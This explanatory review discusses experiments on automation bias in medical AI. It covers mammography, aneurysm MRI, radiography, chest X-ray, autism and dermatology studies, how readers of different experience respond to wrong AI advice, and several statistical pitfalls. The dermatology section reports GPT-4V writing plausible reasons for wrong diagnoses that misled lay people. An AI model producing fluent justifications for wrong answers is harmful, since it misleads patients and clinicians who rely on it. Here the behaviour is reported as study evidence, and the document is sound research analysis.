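The system's error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, which might have made the radiologists suspicious. But the inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten, although it had been right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms. They rated their own grading skill at two out of ten. They apparently failed to notice many of the system's errors, so suspicion probably did little to protect them from being misled. However, no patient depended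 on the radiologists' answers, so they may have checked less carefully than they would have at work.

### The same readers with and without AI

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing baseline, readings without AI, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. They read every scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. In ten of the scans, the tool had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. The mistakes were the tool's own, but the researchers had picked scans that contained them.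 Like Dratsch and colleagues, they began by showing the readers examples in which the AI was right.

Each group of three gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots. Without the AI, 19 of the residents' ratings were "unremarkable", meaning that there was certainly no aneurysm. When the residents saw the AI's false alarms, only 7 were. The number fell from 18 to 14 among the board-certified radiologists and stayed at 19 among the neuroradiologists.

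The three groups were therefore about equally good at dismissing these spots on their own. That makes it hard to attribute the residents' fall to weaker skill on these cases, an explanation the mammography experiment could not rule out.

Thirty readings allow only rough estimates. Even if all the readings were independent, the residents' fall of 40 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 23 points. The neuroradiologists' result of no change would have a margin of about 24 points, so it is compatible with a real fall of 20. The two groups' changes differ by 40 points, with a margin of about 34. Each resident gave only ten ratings, so two residents could have produced the whole fall of 12. Kim and colleagues found a significant change among the residents and no significant change in the other groups, but they did not report a test of the difference between groups.

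The false alarms also changed what the residents recommended. With the AI, they advised a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, compared with 9 without it. The neuroradiologists did so for 6 of them with the AI and 8 without it.

The residents found every aneurysm with the AI and 69% without it. But their specificity, the share of people without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66% with the AI. Across all nine readers, specificity was 79% both with and without the AI, because the other two groups improved by 9 and 6 points. None of these changes in specificity was statistically significant.

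False alarms are common in this task because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one, and that an AI detects 91.2% of them and correctly clears 83.5% of people without one. Such an AI would be correct for about 84% of people, yet about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. A resident who tends to believe alarms would be misled far more often than the AI's overall accuracy suggests.

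Experts might also act differently in practice than in the study. Some of the more experienced readers told the researchers that, to avoid legal risk, they might order a follow-up for an AI finding they thought improbable. Patients would then have a needless scan even though the radiologist had recognised the false alarm.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to judge whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Each participant saw up to three of 21 examinations, first without AI to provide a baseline, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with its verdict. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

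When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% in their first answers to 49.4% in their final answers, a loss of 9.6 percentage points. The qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%, a loss of 4.3 points. The direction of this difference matches the other experiments, but the evidence for it is very weak. The final figures come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, so each has a margin of error of at least 13 points. The first answers also concerned single images, while the final answers concerned whole examinations. The published percentages are averages across examinations, and counting every decision equally narrows the gap, with losses of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers.

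Students and radiographers differed more clearly in how often they said the AI had changed their diagnosis, which was 32.7% of the time for students and 19.3% for radiographers. Yet when the AI was right, students gained 13.0 points and radiographers 14.7. Students seem to have changed their minds more often without benefiting more from correct advice.

### The same cases with right and wrong advice

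Another way to deal with differences in difficulty is to attach right and wrong advice to the same case. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT to generate 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked. Each report had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate. For each case, about half of the 20 radiology residents saw one version and the rest saw the other.

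The ten residents in their first three years chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with right advice and 45.3% with wrong advice. In cancer cases, wrong advice cut their accuracy from 92% to 48%. The ten in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 90.7% with right advice and 89.3% with wrong advice. Accuracy fell 30.6 points more in the less experienced group, with a margin of error of about 18 points if the decisions were independent.

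The advanced residents could also tell the AI's right estimates from its wrong ones. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 among the early-stage residents. These ratings are more direct evidence of that ability than accuracy alone, because a user who ignored all advice would also be equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong.

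Oddly, residents in their fourth or fifth year lost only about one point here, while Dratsch's moderately experienced radiologists, who averaged 5.4 years of experience, lost more than 56. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The residents read written descriptions of the findings rather than interpreting images. The misleading estimates also differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knew what the described findings usually meant could easily see that the AI's number was wrong. A BI-RADS score is harder to check against the mammogram, and experience may protect people less when they cannot easily check the advice.

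The study with the most extreme contrast also has the fewest decisions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to each read the records of four children and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, the clinicians had software that highlighted behaviours matching the diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. The software was wrong on two of the eight cases in the experiment.

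With the software, overall accuracy was similar for trainees (55%) and clinicians who had completed their training (59%). But trainees scored 69% when the software was right and 0% when it was wrong, while trained clinicians scored 56% and 67%.

But the trainees' 0% is 0 out of 4 decisions, and the 67% is 4 out of 6. If a trainee had rejected the software's suggestion in one of those four decisions, the trainees' score would have been 25%. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction between training and the correctness of the advice (p = 0.031), but they used an analysis of variance, which is unreliable for so few yes-or-no results. An exact test of only the wrong-advice decisions gives a p-value of about 0.08.

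One of the two wrong-advice cases was also flawed because the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the record stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Four of the six clinicians who had the software still made the wrong decision. Three of the six who read the same record without it did too, so the software can't explain all the errors.

### How far the experiments agree

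In all five experiments that compared cohorts, the less experienced users did worse when the AI was wrong. The designs differ too much for an average to be meaningful. In the table, the first figure in each pair is accuracy in the comparison condition and the second is accuracy with wrong advice. For Kim and colleagues, the figures are the share of falsely marked spots that readers rated as unremarkable.

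| Experiment | Least experienced | Most experienced | Comparison condition | Wrong-advice decisions (least, most experienced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% | Other cases, right advice | About 130 and 60 |
| Kim and colleagues | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% | Same cases, no AI | 30 and 30 |
| Rainey and colleagues | 59% → 49% | 69% → 64% | Own answers before the AI's | 53 and 39 |
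| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% | Same cases, right advice | 75 and 75 |
| Leroy and colleagues | 69% → 0% | 56% → 67% | Other cases, right advice | 4 and 6 |

Together, the experiments are good evidence that people early in their training are more vulnerable to wrong advice than specialists are, at least in short tests with many errors. The aneurysm experiment and the one with fictional breast cases are the strongest evidence, because each rules out an explanation that the mammography experiment left open. The radiography and autism experiments agree but add little. It is far less certain how well protected specialists are. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI did.

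The experiments also don't show that each additional year of practice helps. Most of them compare trainees with qualified people, and the more senior group often had more specialist training as well as more years of practice. The advanced residents had completed a breast-imaging rotation, and the most experienced aneurysm readers were certified neuroradiologists. Specific training in the task could account for much of the apparent effect of experience. That would also fit a larger experiment with 140 radiologists, in which years of experience did little to predict how AI affected their performance.

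## 140 radiologists whose experience did not predict the effect of AI

Most of the experiments that compared trainees with specialists had fewer than 30 participants. A much larger experiment with practising radiologists seems to contradict their finding that experience helps.

### How the experiment worked

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. For each possible finding, such as a cloudy area in the lung, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. An earlier version of the paper dates from 2023, and other researchers have since reanalysed the data.

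The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and AI predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The AI, a Stanford model called CheXpert, used only the image and gave a probability for each finding. No errors were added to its predictions. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

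The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, a different 15 under each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Every radiologist therefore did some readings without AI.

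Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists also read every case. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with these specialists, counting a finding as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

### Why an accurate AI did not help

Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI gave the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time. By this measure it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%.

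Yet the radiologists were no more accurate with AI. On the two main findings that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, their answers without AI or clinical history were on average 22.6 points from the correct answer, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 100 (present). With AI, they were 0.3 points further away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 4%.

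The average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was near zero, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model uses the odds that a finding is present:

log(odds with AI) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

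The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the AI gives that prediction to patients with the finding and how often it gives it to patients without the finding. A perfect reasoner would set both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and count only the evidence from the AI that their own reading did not already contain. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that an independent second opinion would deserve.

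But the AI used the same X-ray as the radiologist, so its prediction was not an independent second opinion. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint patch and puts the probability of disease at 30%. Based on the same patch, the AI makes a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the AI has detected nothing else, its prediction adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence, even at a weight of 0.26, will go up to about 38% (leaving *d* at 1 for simplicity).

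Underweighting alone would not explain why AI sometimes made the radiologists worse, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still benefits. Counting the same evidence twice can push them too far, or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues used the model to sort readings into three groups:

| What the model predicts | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
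| Moves the right way, not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. The radiologists generally underused the AI but were still misled by it in particular cases, so a group that underweights advice on average can also over-rely on it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better.

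### Who gained and who lost

An average effect near zero could mean that AI had little effect on anyone, or that it helped some radiologists and hurt others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data from 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the five specialists' average, without converting that average into a yes-or-no answer. If the specialists averaged 95 and the radiologist said 80, the error was 15 points. The treatment effect is a radiologist's average error without AI minus the average error with it, so a positive number means AI helped.

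AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points. These effects look small partly because most patients have few of the 15 findings, and radiologists easily dismiss the rest. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.914 to 5.563.

Yu and colleagues then asked how well one could predict who would benefit from AI. As a benchmark, they split the radiologists by their actual treatment effects, which nobody could know beforehand. The half with the higher effects gained 0.472 points on average, and the other half lost 0.357.

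Next they tried to predict the effects from three characteristics: whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience (the median), specialised in chest radiology, or had used AI tools before. They fitted the model on half of the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

| How the radiologists were split | Larger benefit | Smaller benefit |
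|---|---|---|
| By their actual treatment effects | +0.472 | −0.357 |
| By the benefit predicted from the three characteristics | +0.070 | +0.091 |

The radiologists the model predicted would benefit more from AI actually gained very slightly less. None of the three characteristics predicted the benefit on its own either.

The three characteristics could still have some predictive value that the experiment was too small to detect, but they can't account for most of the differences between radiologists. Each of the two averages in the bottom row has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Assuming they are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 0.45 points, more than half of the 0.83-point gap in the ideal split.

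Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both papers, argues for tailoring AI assistance to the individual in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* Since the obvious characteristics don't predict who will benefit, Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the tool on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. The test would have to be long enough to distinguish a real effect from chance.

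### Separating real differences from luck

Most of the 140 radiologists read only 30 patients with AI and 30 without. A radiologist who happened to get easier patients with AI would seem to have benefited from it even if it had no effect. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with *empirical Bayes shrinkage*, which moves each radiologist's result towards the group average and moves the least reliable results the most.

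An invented example shows the steps:

1. Measure the spread of the results and estimate how much of it is noise. Suppose the radiologists' measured effects have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.0, and chance differences between cases would produce a variance of 0.6 on their own.
2. Subtract the noise. The real differences between radiologists then have a variance of 0.4.
3. For each radiologist, divide the real variance by the sum of the real variance and that person's noise variance. The result is the share of the person's distance from the average to keep.

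If the average effect is 0.1, the variance of true effects between radiologists is 0.4, and one radiologist's measured effect is 2.1 with a noise variance of 0.6, the estimate keeps 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 40%, of the measured effect's distance from the average. It shrinks to 0.1 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.9. A radiologist with the same measured effect but many more cases might have a noise variance of only 0.1. That estimate would keep 80% of the distance and shrink only to 1.7.

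Without shrinkage, the ideal split would exaggerate the differences between radiologists, because splitting any list of numbers at its median produces a high half and a low half, even if the numbers vary only by chance. For the same reason, the tiny p-value that Yu and colleagues report for the gap between the halves is weak evidence that radiologists differ. The sizeable gap that remained after shrinkage is better evidence.

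### How reusing cases creates a false pattern

The weakest radiologists have the most room to improve, so it seems natural to expect them to benefit most from AI. Comparing each person's unaided score with their improvement is an unreliable way to test this, because it can show a strong link where none exists.

Suppose four radiologists each get 7 cases in 10 right in the long run, with or without AI. Each reads two sets of ten cases without AI and the same two sets with it. Without AI, each radiologist gets either 5 or 9 right in each set by chance. With AI, each happens to get exactly 7 right in both sets.

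| Radiologist | Cases 1–10, no AI | Cases 11–20, no AI | All 20, no AI | All 20, with AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 18 | 14 | −4 |

Radiologist A was unlucky without AI and radiologist D was lucky, and neither kind of luck lasted. As a result, the AI appears to have helped the weakest radiologist, A, and harmed the strongest, D. This is *regression to the mean*. The bad luck that makes A look weak also makes A's improvement look large.

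*Split sampling* avoids this by measuring skill and improvement on different cases. On the first ten cases, A and B appear weak and C and D appear strong. On the other ten, A goes from 5 to 7 with AI and B from 9 to 7, so their average gain is zero. C also goes from 5 to 7 and D from 9 to 7, so the average gain is zero in both groups and the false link between skill and improvement disappears.

The false link can be large. In *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain stimulation, Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) generated random, unrelated "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary people, with a treatment that had no effect. When they split the people by their first score, the lower half improved significantly and the upper half declined significantly. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes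 a similar mistake in trials of blood-pressure drugs. The drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest pressure, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used more suitable methods.

Yu and colleagues showed the effect in their own data. When they measured both unaided error and improvement on all the cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.357 points more improvement from AI, and the association was highly significant. They then repeated the analysis with split sampling, measuring improvement on one case at a time and unaided error on the radiologist's other cases. The association was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

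They also corrected for noise in the unaided scores, which split sampling does not remove. Such noise makes the estimated slope flatter than the true one, so without the correction they could have missed a real link.

Regression to the mean may also affect one result in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI helped when radiologists had been uncertain without it and did harm when they had been confident that a finding was absent. But they grouped the readings by the same unaided answers that served as the baseline. A radiologist who happened to say 50% the first time might well give a firmer answer on a second reading even without AI. The results grouped by the AI's confidence don't have this problem, because the AI's prediction doesn't depend on chance variation in the radiologist's answers.

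### Weaker radiologists may gain more after all

Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) also used split sampling but included all 227 radiologists. Martin converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers and measured how much more often the answers were right with AI. The average improvement across the 15 findings was 0.52 percentage points.

Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy improved more, but this link alone just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). It became stronger when Martin also accounted for calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation less accurate without AI gained 0.69 points more from it (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated also gained more, although calibration alone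 did not predict the gain.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, since the earlier analysis may have had too few radiologists to detect the link between lower accuracy and larger gains. Martin also tried to reconstruct the group of 140, which, judging by the earlier analysis's code, left out people who saw the AI's predictions sequentially. In that smaller group, the link was in the same direction as in the full group but was not significant, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a stronger link.

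The link between radiologists' skill and the effect of AI was in the same direction in every variant of the analysis that Martin tried, although the analysis was not preregistered. A radiologist with three years of practice can be more accurate than one with twenty. The results are therefore compatible with AI helping weaker radiologists slightly more, even if it is hard to identify them from their years of practice.

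### When the AI was wrong

The size of the AI's own error was a much better guide to its effect than anything about the radiologist. Yu and colleagues grouped the readings by how far the AI's probability was from the specialists' average:

| Error in the AI's prediction | Average effect on the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.679 |
| 20 to 40 points | −1.509 |
| 40 to 60 points | −3.556 |
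| 60 to 80 points | −6.569 |
| Over 80 points | −16.845 |

Practising radiologists were clearly susceptible to wrong advice. The last figure is less certain than the first, because it comes from only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 for AI errors under 20 points. These counts include readings with and without AI. Each prediction had about 44 such readings on average, so the 371 probably came from about eight predictions. A few unusually persuasive errors could have produced most of the effect, which has a confidence interval of −24.3 to −9.4.

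Errors that large were also too rare to affect the average much. Averaged over all of the experiment's roughly 215,000 readings, the accurate predictions contributed a benefit of about 0.56 points and the largest errors a loss of about 0.03. The overall effect was a benefit of about 0.08 points, so most of the harm must have come from fairly ordinary errors of between 20 and 80 points, which affected 18% of readings and caused a loss of about 0.45 points.

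Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount, and some of the low ones helped. This resembles the aneurysm experiment, in which false alarms misled the residents. But the cases that the AI overestimates may differ from those it underestimates, and Yu and colleagues caution that their results don't show how radiologists reason about the AI's predictions.

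### Are novices still at greater risk?

Yu and colleagues write that their findings challenge earlier work linking experience to the effect of AI, including the mammography experiment. But every radiologist in that experiment read with AI, so it could not measure how AI changed their performance. The two results can both be true, because the mammography experiment measured how often radiologists were right when the AI was wrong.

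Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases. Less experienced radiologists gain 3 percentage points in accuracy when it is right and lose 27 when it is wrong. More experienced ones gain 1 point and lose 9. The average effect is zero for both groups (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), although wrong advice lowers the less experienced group's accuracy by three times as much.

Yu and colleagues split their results by experience and by the AI's error, but not by both together, so they would have missed a pattern like this. In about 39,000 of the readings, the AI's prediction was off by at least 20 points, which should be enough data for a useful comparison. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies of three-dimensional mammography, has the same limitation. It reports no significant improvement with AI for either junior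 or senior radiologists, but one cannot tell from an overall effect whether wrong advice misled the juniors more.

The participants also differed in seniority. The experiments with the clearest effects of experience included residents, some of them new to the task, while all the chest X-ray participants were practising radiologists, for whom reading chest X-rays is basic work. Splitting them at six years of experience compares established radiologists with somewhat less established ones. If most of the protection against wrong advice comes from early training, even the less experienced half would already have had that protection.

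These two differences, in what the researchers measured and whom they studied, could explain most of the apparent disagreement. They do not explain why specialising in chest radiology did not predict the effect of AI. If specific training in a task protects people, the specialists should have had some advantage. Perhaps they did when the AI was wrong, but they also ignored good advice, which cancelled the advantage in the average. There may also have been too few specialists to detect an advantage, since they made up only 35 of the 136 radiologists.

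The evidence that novices are at special risk is therefore strongest for trainees who receive wrong advice. It does not show that, among qualified radiologists, those with fewer years of practice are harmed more by AI overall. Based on these data, a hospital would have no good reason to expect better results from giving a tool only to its senior staff.

Radiologists also differ widely in daily practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% at first and 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they learned that the tool's alerts were usually right or began to check them less carefully.

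## Lay people, medical students and doctors diagnosing skin disease with AI explanations

The chest X-ray experiment compared only practising radiologists, so differences in training could have little effect on its results. Two experiments on skin disease covered a much wider range of users, from people with no medical background to doctors with more than 20 years of practice. They also tested whether explaining the AI's advice makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

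Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to judge from photographs whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They gave 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students the harder task of naming the disease in photographs of rashes and other skin problems. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, but the detailed figures that follow come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version from the lead researcher's department, gives the same main results for lay people, rounded.

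### Four displays and two orders

Each participant judged 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark skin. The AI really made the mistakes that participants saw, but the researchers chose the photographs so that every lay person saw ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones. Doctors and students saw an average of 9.5 right and 2.5 wrong. They typed three possible diagnoses per case, and the main measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis was right.

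Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- *Plain diagnosis*: the AI's answer and how confident it was.
- *Heatmap*: the same, plus colours marking the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI.
- *Similar images*: the same, plus three photographs of other patients with the condition that the AI had named.
- *Language-model explanation*: the same, plus a few lines of text giving reasons for the diagnosis.

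A separate image model made each diagnosis, and OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked it to explain why, so it also produced reasons for wrong diagnoses. In one case, the image model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person would have had trouble seeing that it was misleading here.

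The participants also worked in one of two orders. In the human-first order, they made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and answered again. In the AI-first order, they saw the photograph and the advice together, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Only the human-first participants, roughly half of each group, answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the figures for how AI changed accuracy must come from them.

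### Lay people gained more and lost more with text explanations

With AI, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

The next table splits the change by display and by whether the AI was right. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel out.

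| Display | Average change | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Language-model explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

For language-model explanations, the average combines ten cases with right advice and two with wrong advice:

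(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 11.2 − 3.5 = 7.7 points

The break-even accuracy is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. If the AI were less accurate than that, lay people who read its explanations would do worse than they would alone. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so on average they did better with it than alone.

The break-even point is almost the same for all four displays, because the text explanation increased the gain and the loss by similar proportions. Compared with a plain diagnosis, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. It therefore improves average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Patients whose cases the AI tends to get wrong are worse off. If the AI were right only half the time for a subgroup of patients, lay people's accuracy on those cases would fall by 3.0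 points with a plain diagnosis and 3.9 with a text explanation, even though the text still looked like the best display overall.

These break-even points give a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. They also apply to a set of photographs in which half the moles were melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people worry about at home.

In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. That is true in percentage points, but partly because lay people's accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. If they were about 70% accurate alone, both on cases the model got right and on cases it got wrong, right advice could add at most 30 points and wrong advice could remove up to 70. With text explanations,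 they achieved about 45% of the possible gain and suffered 30% of the possible loss. They were somewhat more responsive to right advice than to wrong advice, but not by enough to make them safe with a poor AI.

There is moderate evidence that text is more persuasive than a plain diagnosis. Neither the larger gain nor the larger loss with text was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and 0.11), but the gap between the two was significantly wider (p = 0.03). Text did not differ significantly from similar images in either case. Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. When the AI was right, text they rated as poor still raised lay people's accuracy by over 11 points more than heatmaps they rated as poor, which is a stronger sign that lay people were responding to fluency.

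### Doctors had little accuracy to lose

Doctors' top-1 accuracy was 11.5% without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by at most 2.1 points with any display, and none of those changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors, and Zewe reports that clinicians caught the errors.

Wrong advice can lower doctors' accuracy only on cases they would have diagnosed correctly without AI. If doctors were as accurate on the wrong-advice cases as on the rest, they would have diagnosed about 11.5% of them correctly without AI. Following every piece of wrong advice could then have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only about 11.5 points. Statisticians call this a *floor effect*.

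If doctors had given up 30% of their right answers, as the lay people who read text explanations did, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points, or about five decisions. About 75 doctors worked in the human-first order, and each saw two wrong AI diagnoses among the four diseases in the main analysis. That makes around 150 decisions, of which they would have had about 17 right at first.

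The evidence comparing displays is even weaker. With about 19 human-first doctors per display, each display had roughly four right answers that wrong advice could have overturned. When the AI was wrong, the estimated difference between text explanations and a plain diagnosis was 2.8 points in favour of the text. The margin of error was about 12 points either way, which is more than the 11.5 points that could have been lost in total.

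Accuracy also does not capture deference that replaces one wrong answer with another, which matters in this task. Suppose a doctor looks at a Lyme disease rash and types "psoriasis", then sees the AI's wrong diagnosis of eczema and switches to it. The doctor was wrong before and after, so accuracy stays the same. The four outcomes in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* do not cover this case either, because each requires the user or the AI to be right. The case could not arise in the mole task, since with two options a wrong user and a wrong AI always agree. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would show much more directly whether they resisted it.

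Some of the apparent resistance to wrong advice may be a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first. If wrong advice had no effect, the overall figures imply that doctors shown the right diagnosis put it first just under 40% of the time and included it somewhere in their three diagnoses about 70% of the time. People who often rank the AI's answer second or third will rarely let it replace a right first answer, whether or not they can recognise its mistakes.

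None of this shows that doctors were misled. They may well have been resilient, but the task was a poor test of resilience because they were nearly always wrong unaided.

Doctors gained least from text explanations, which raised their top-1 accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for an AI diagnosis without an explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the diagnosis alone, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with text. Doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with text explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

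Explanations can also help dermatologists, who know more about skin disease than primary care doctors do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 22 did the same and 20 did worse. The average gain does not show how they did when the AI was wrong, but their accuracy was high enough at the start that it could have fallen a lot.

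### Medical students on the same task

Lay people and doctors did different tasks, so a difference between them could come from the task rather than medical training. The medical students did the same task as the doctors, with the same AI and the same pool of photographs, and wrong advice could lower the students' accuracy only a little. Comparing students with doctors therefore gives much better evidence about expertise than comparing lay people with doctors.

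Students relied on the AI more than doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease than among those with less.

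Columbia DBMI goes further and says doctors' resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience, but the preprint does not show a steady trend. Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, the deferential share was 4.4 points lower among those with less than a year, 4.0 points lower at five to ten years, 16.4 points lower at ten to twenty and 3.1 points lower beyond twenty. Of these differences, only the one for ten to twenty years is statistically significant. The group with over twenty years was so small that its true difference could be more than 20 points in either direction.

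A short reasoning test predicted deference better than most of these categories. Participants answered three puzzles in which the obvious answer is usually wrong, such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if ten printers print ten pages in ten seconds. Each correct answer was associated with a 4.4-percentage-point lower chance of being deferential. Someone who solved all three was about 13 points less likely to be deferential than someone who solved none, roughly twice the difference between doctors and students. As with the chest radiologists, years of practice did not predict well how a person would use the AI.

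### Were the most deferential users the weakest?

Xu and colleagues also compared how accurate deferential participants and everyone else were before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential participants were 65.8% accurate and the others 72.5%. Among doctors, the adjusted gap was 19.4 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the users who most need help are also the most easily misled, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to use AI to support weaker staff.

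But they classified each lay person on two wrong-advice cases and each doctor on two or three. Under this classification, as with a simple count of agreements with wrong advice, people with weak diagnostic skill can appear deferential. A lay person who is 60% accurate alone and gives up 30% of right answers when the AI disagrees has a 34% chance of getting both cases wrong. For someone who gives up right answers at the same rate but is 80% accurate alone, the chance is 19%.

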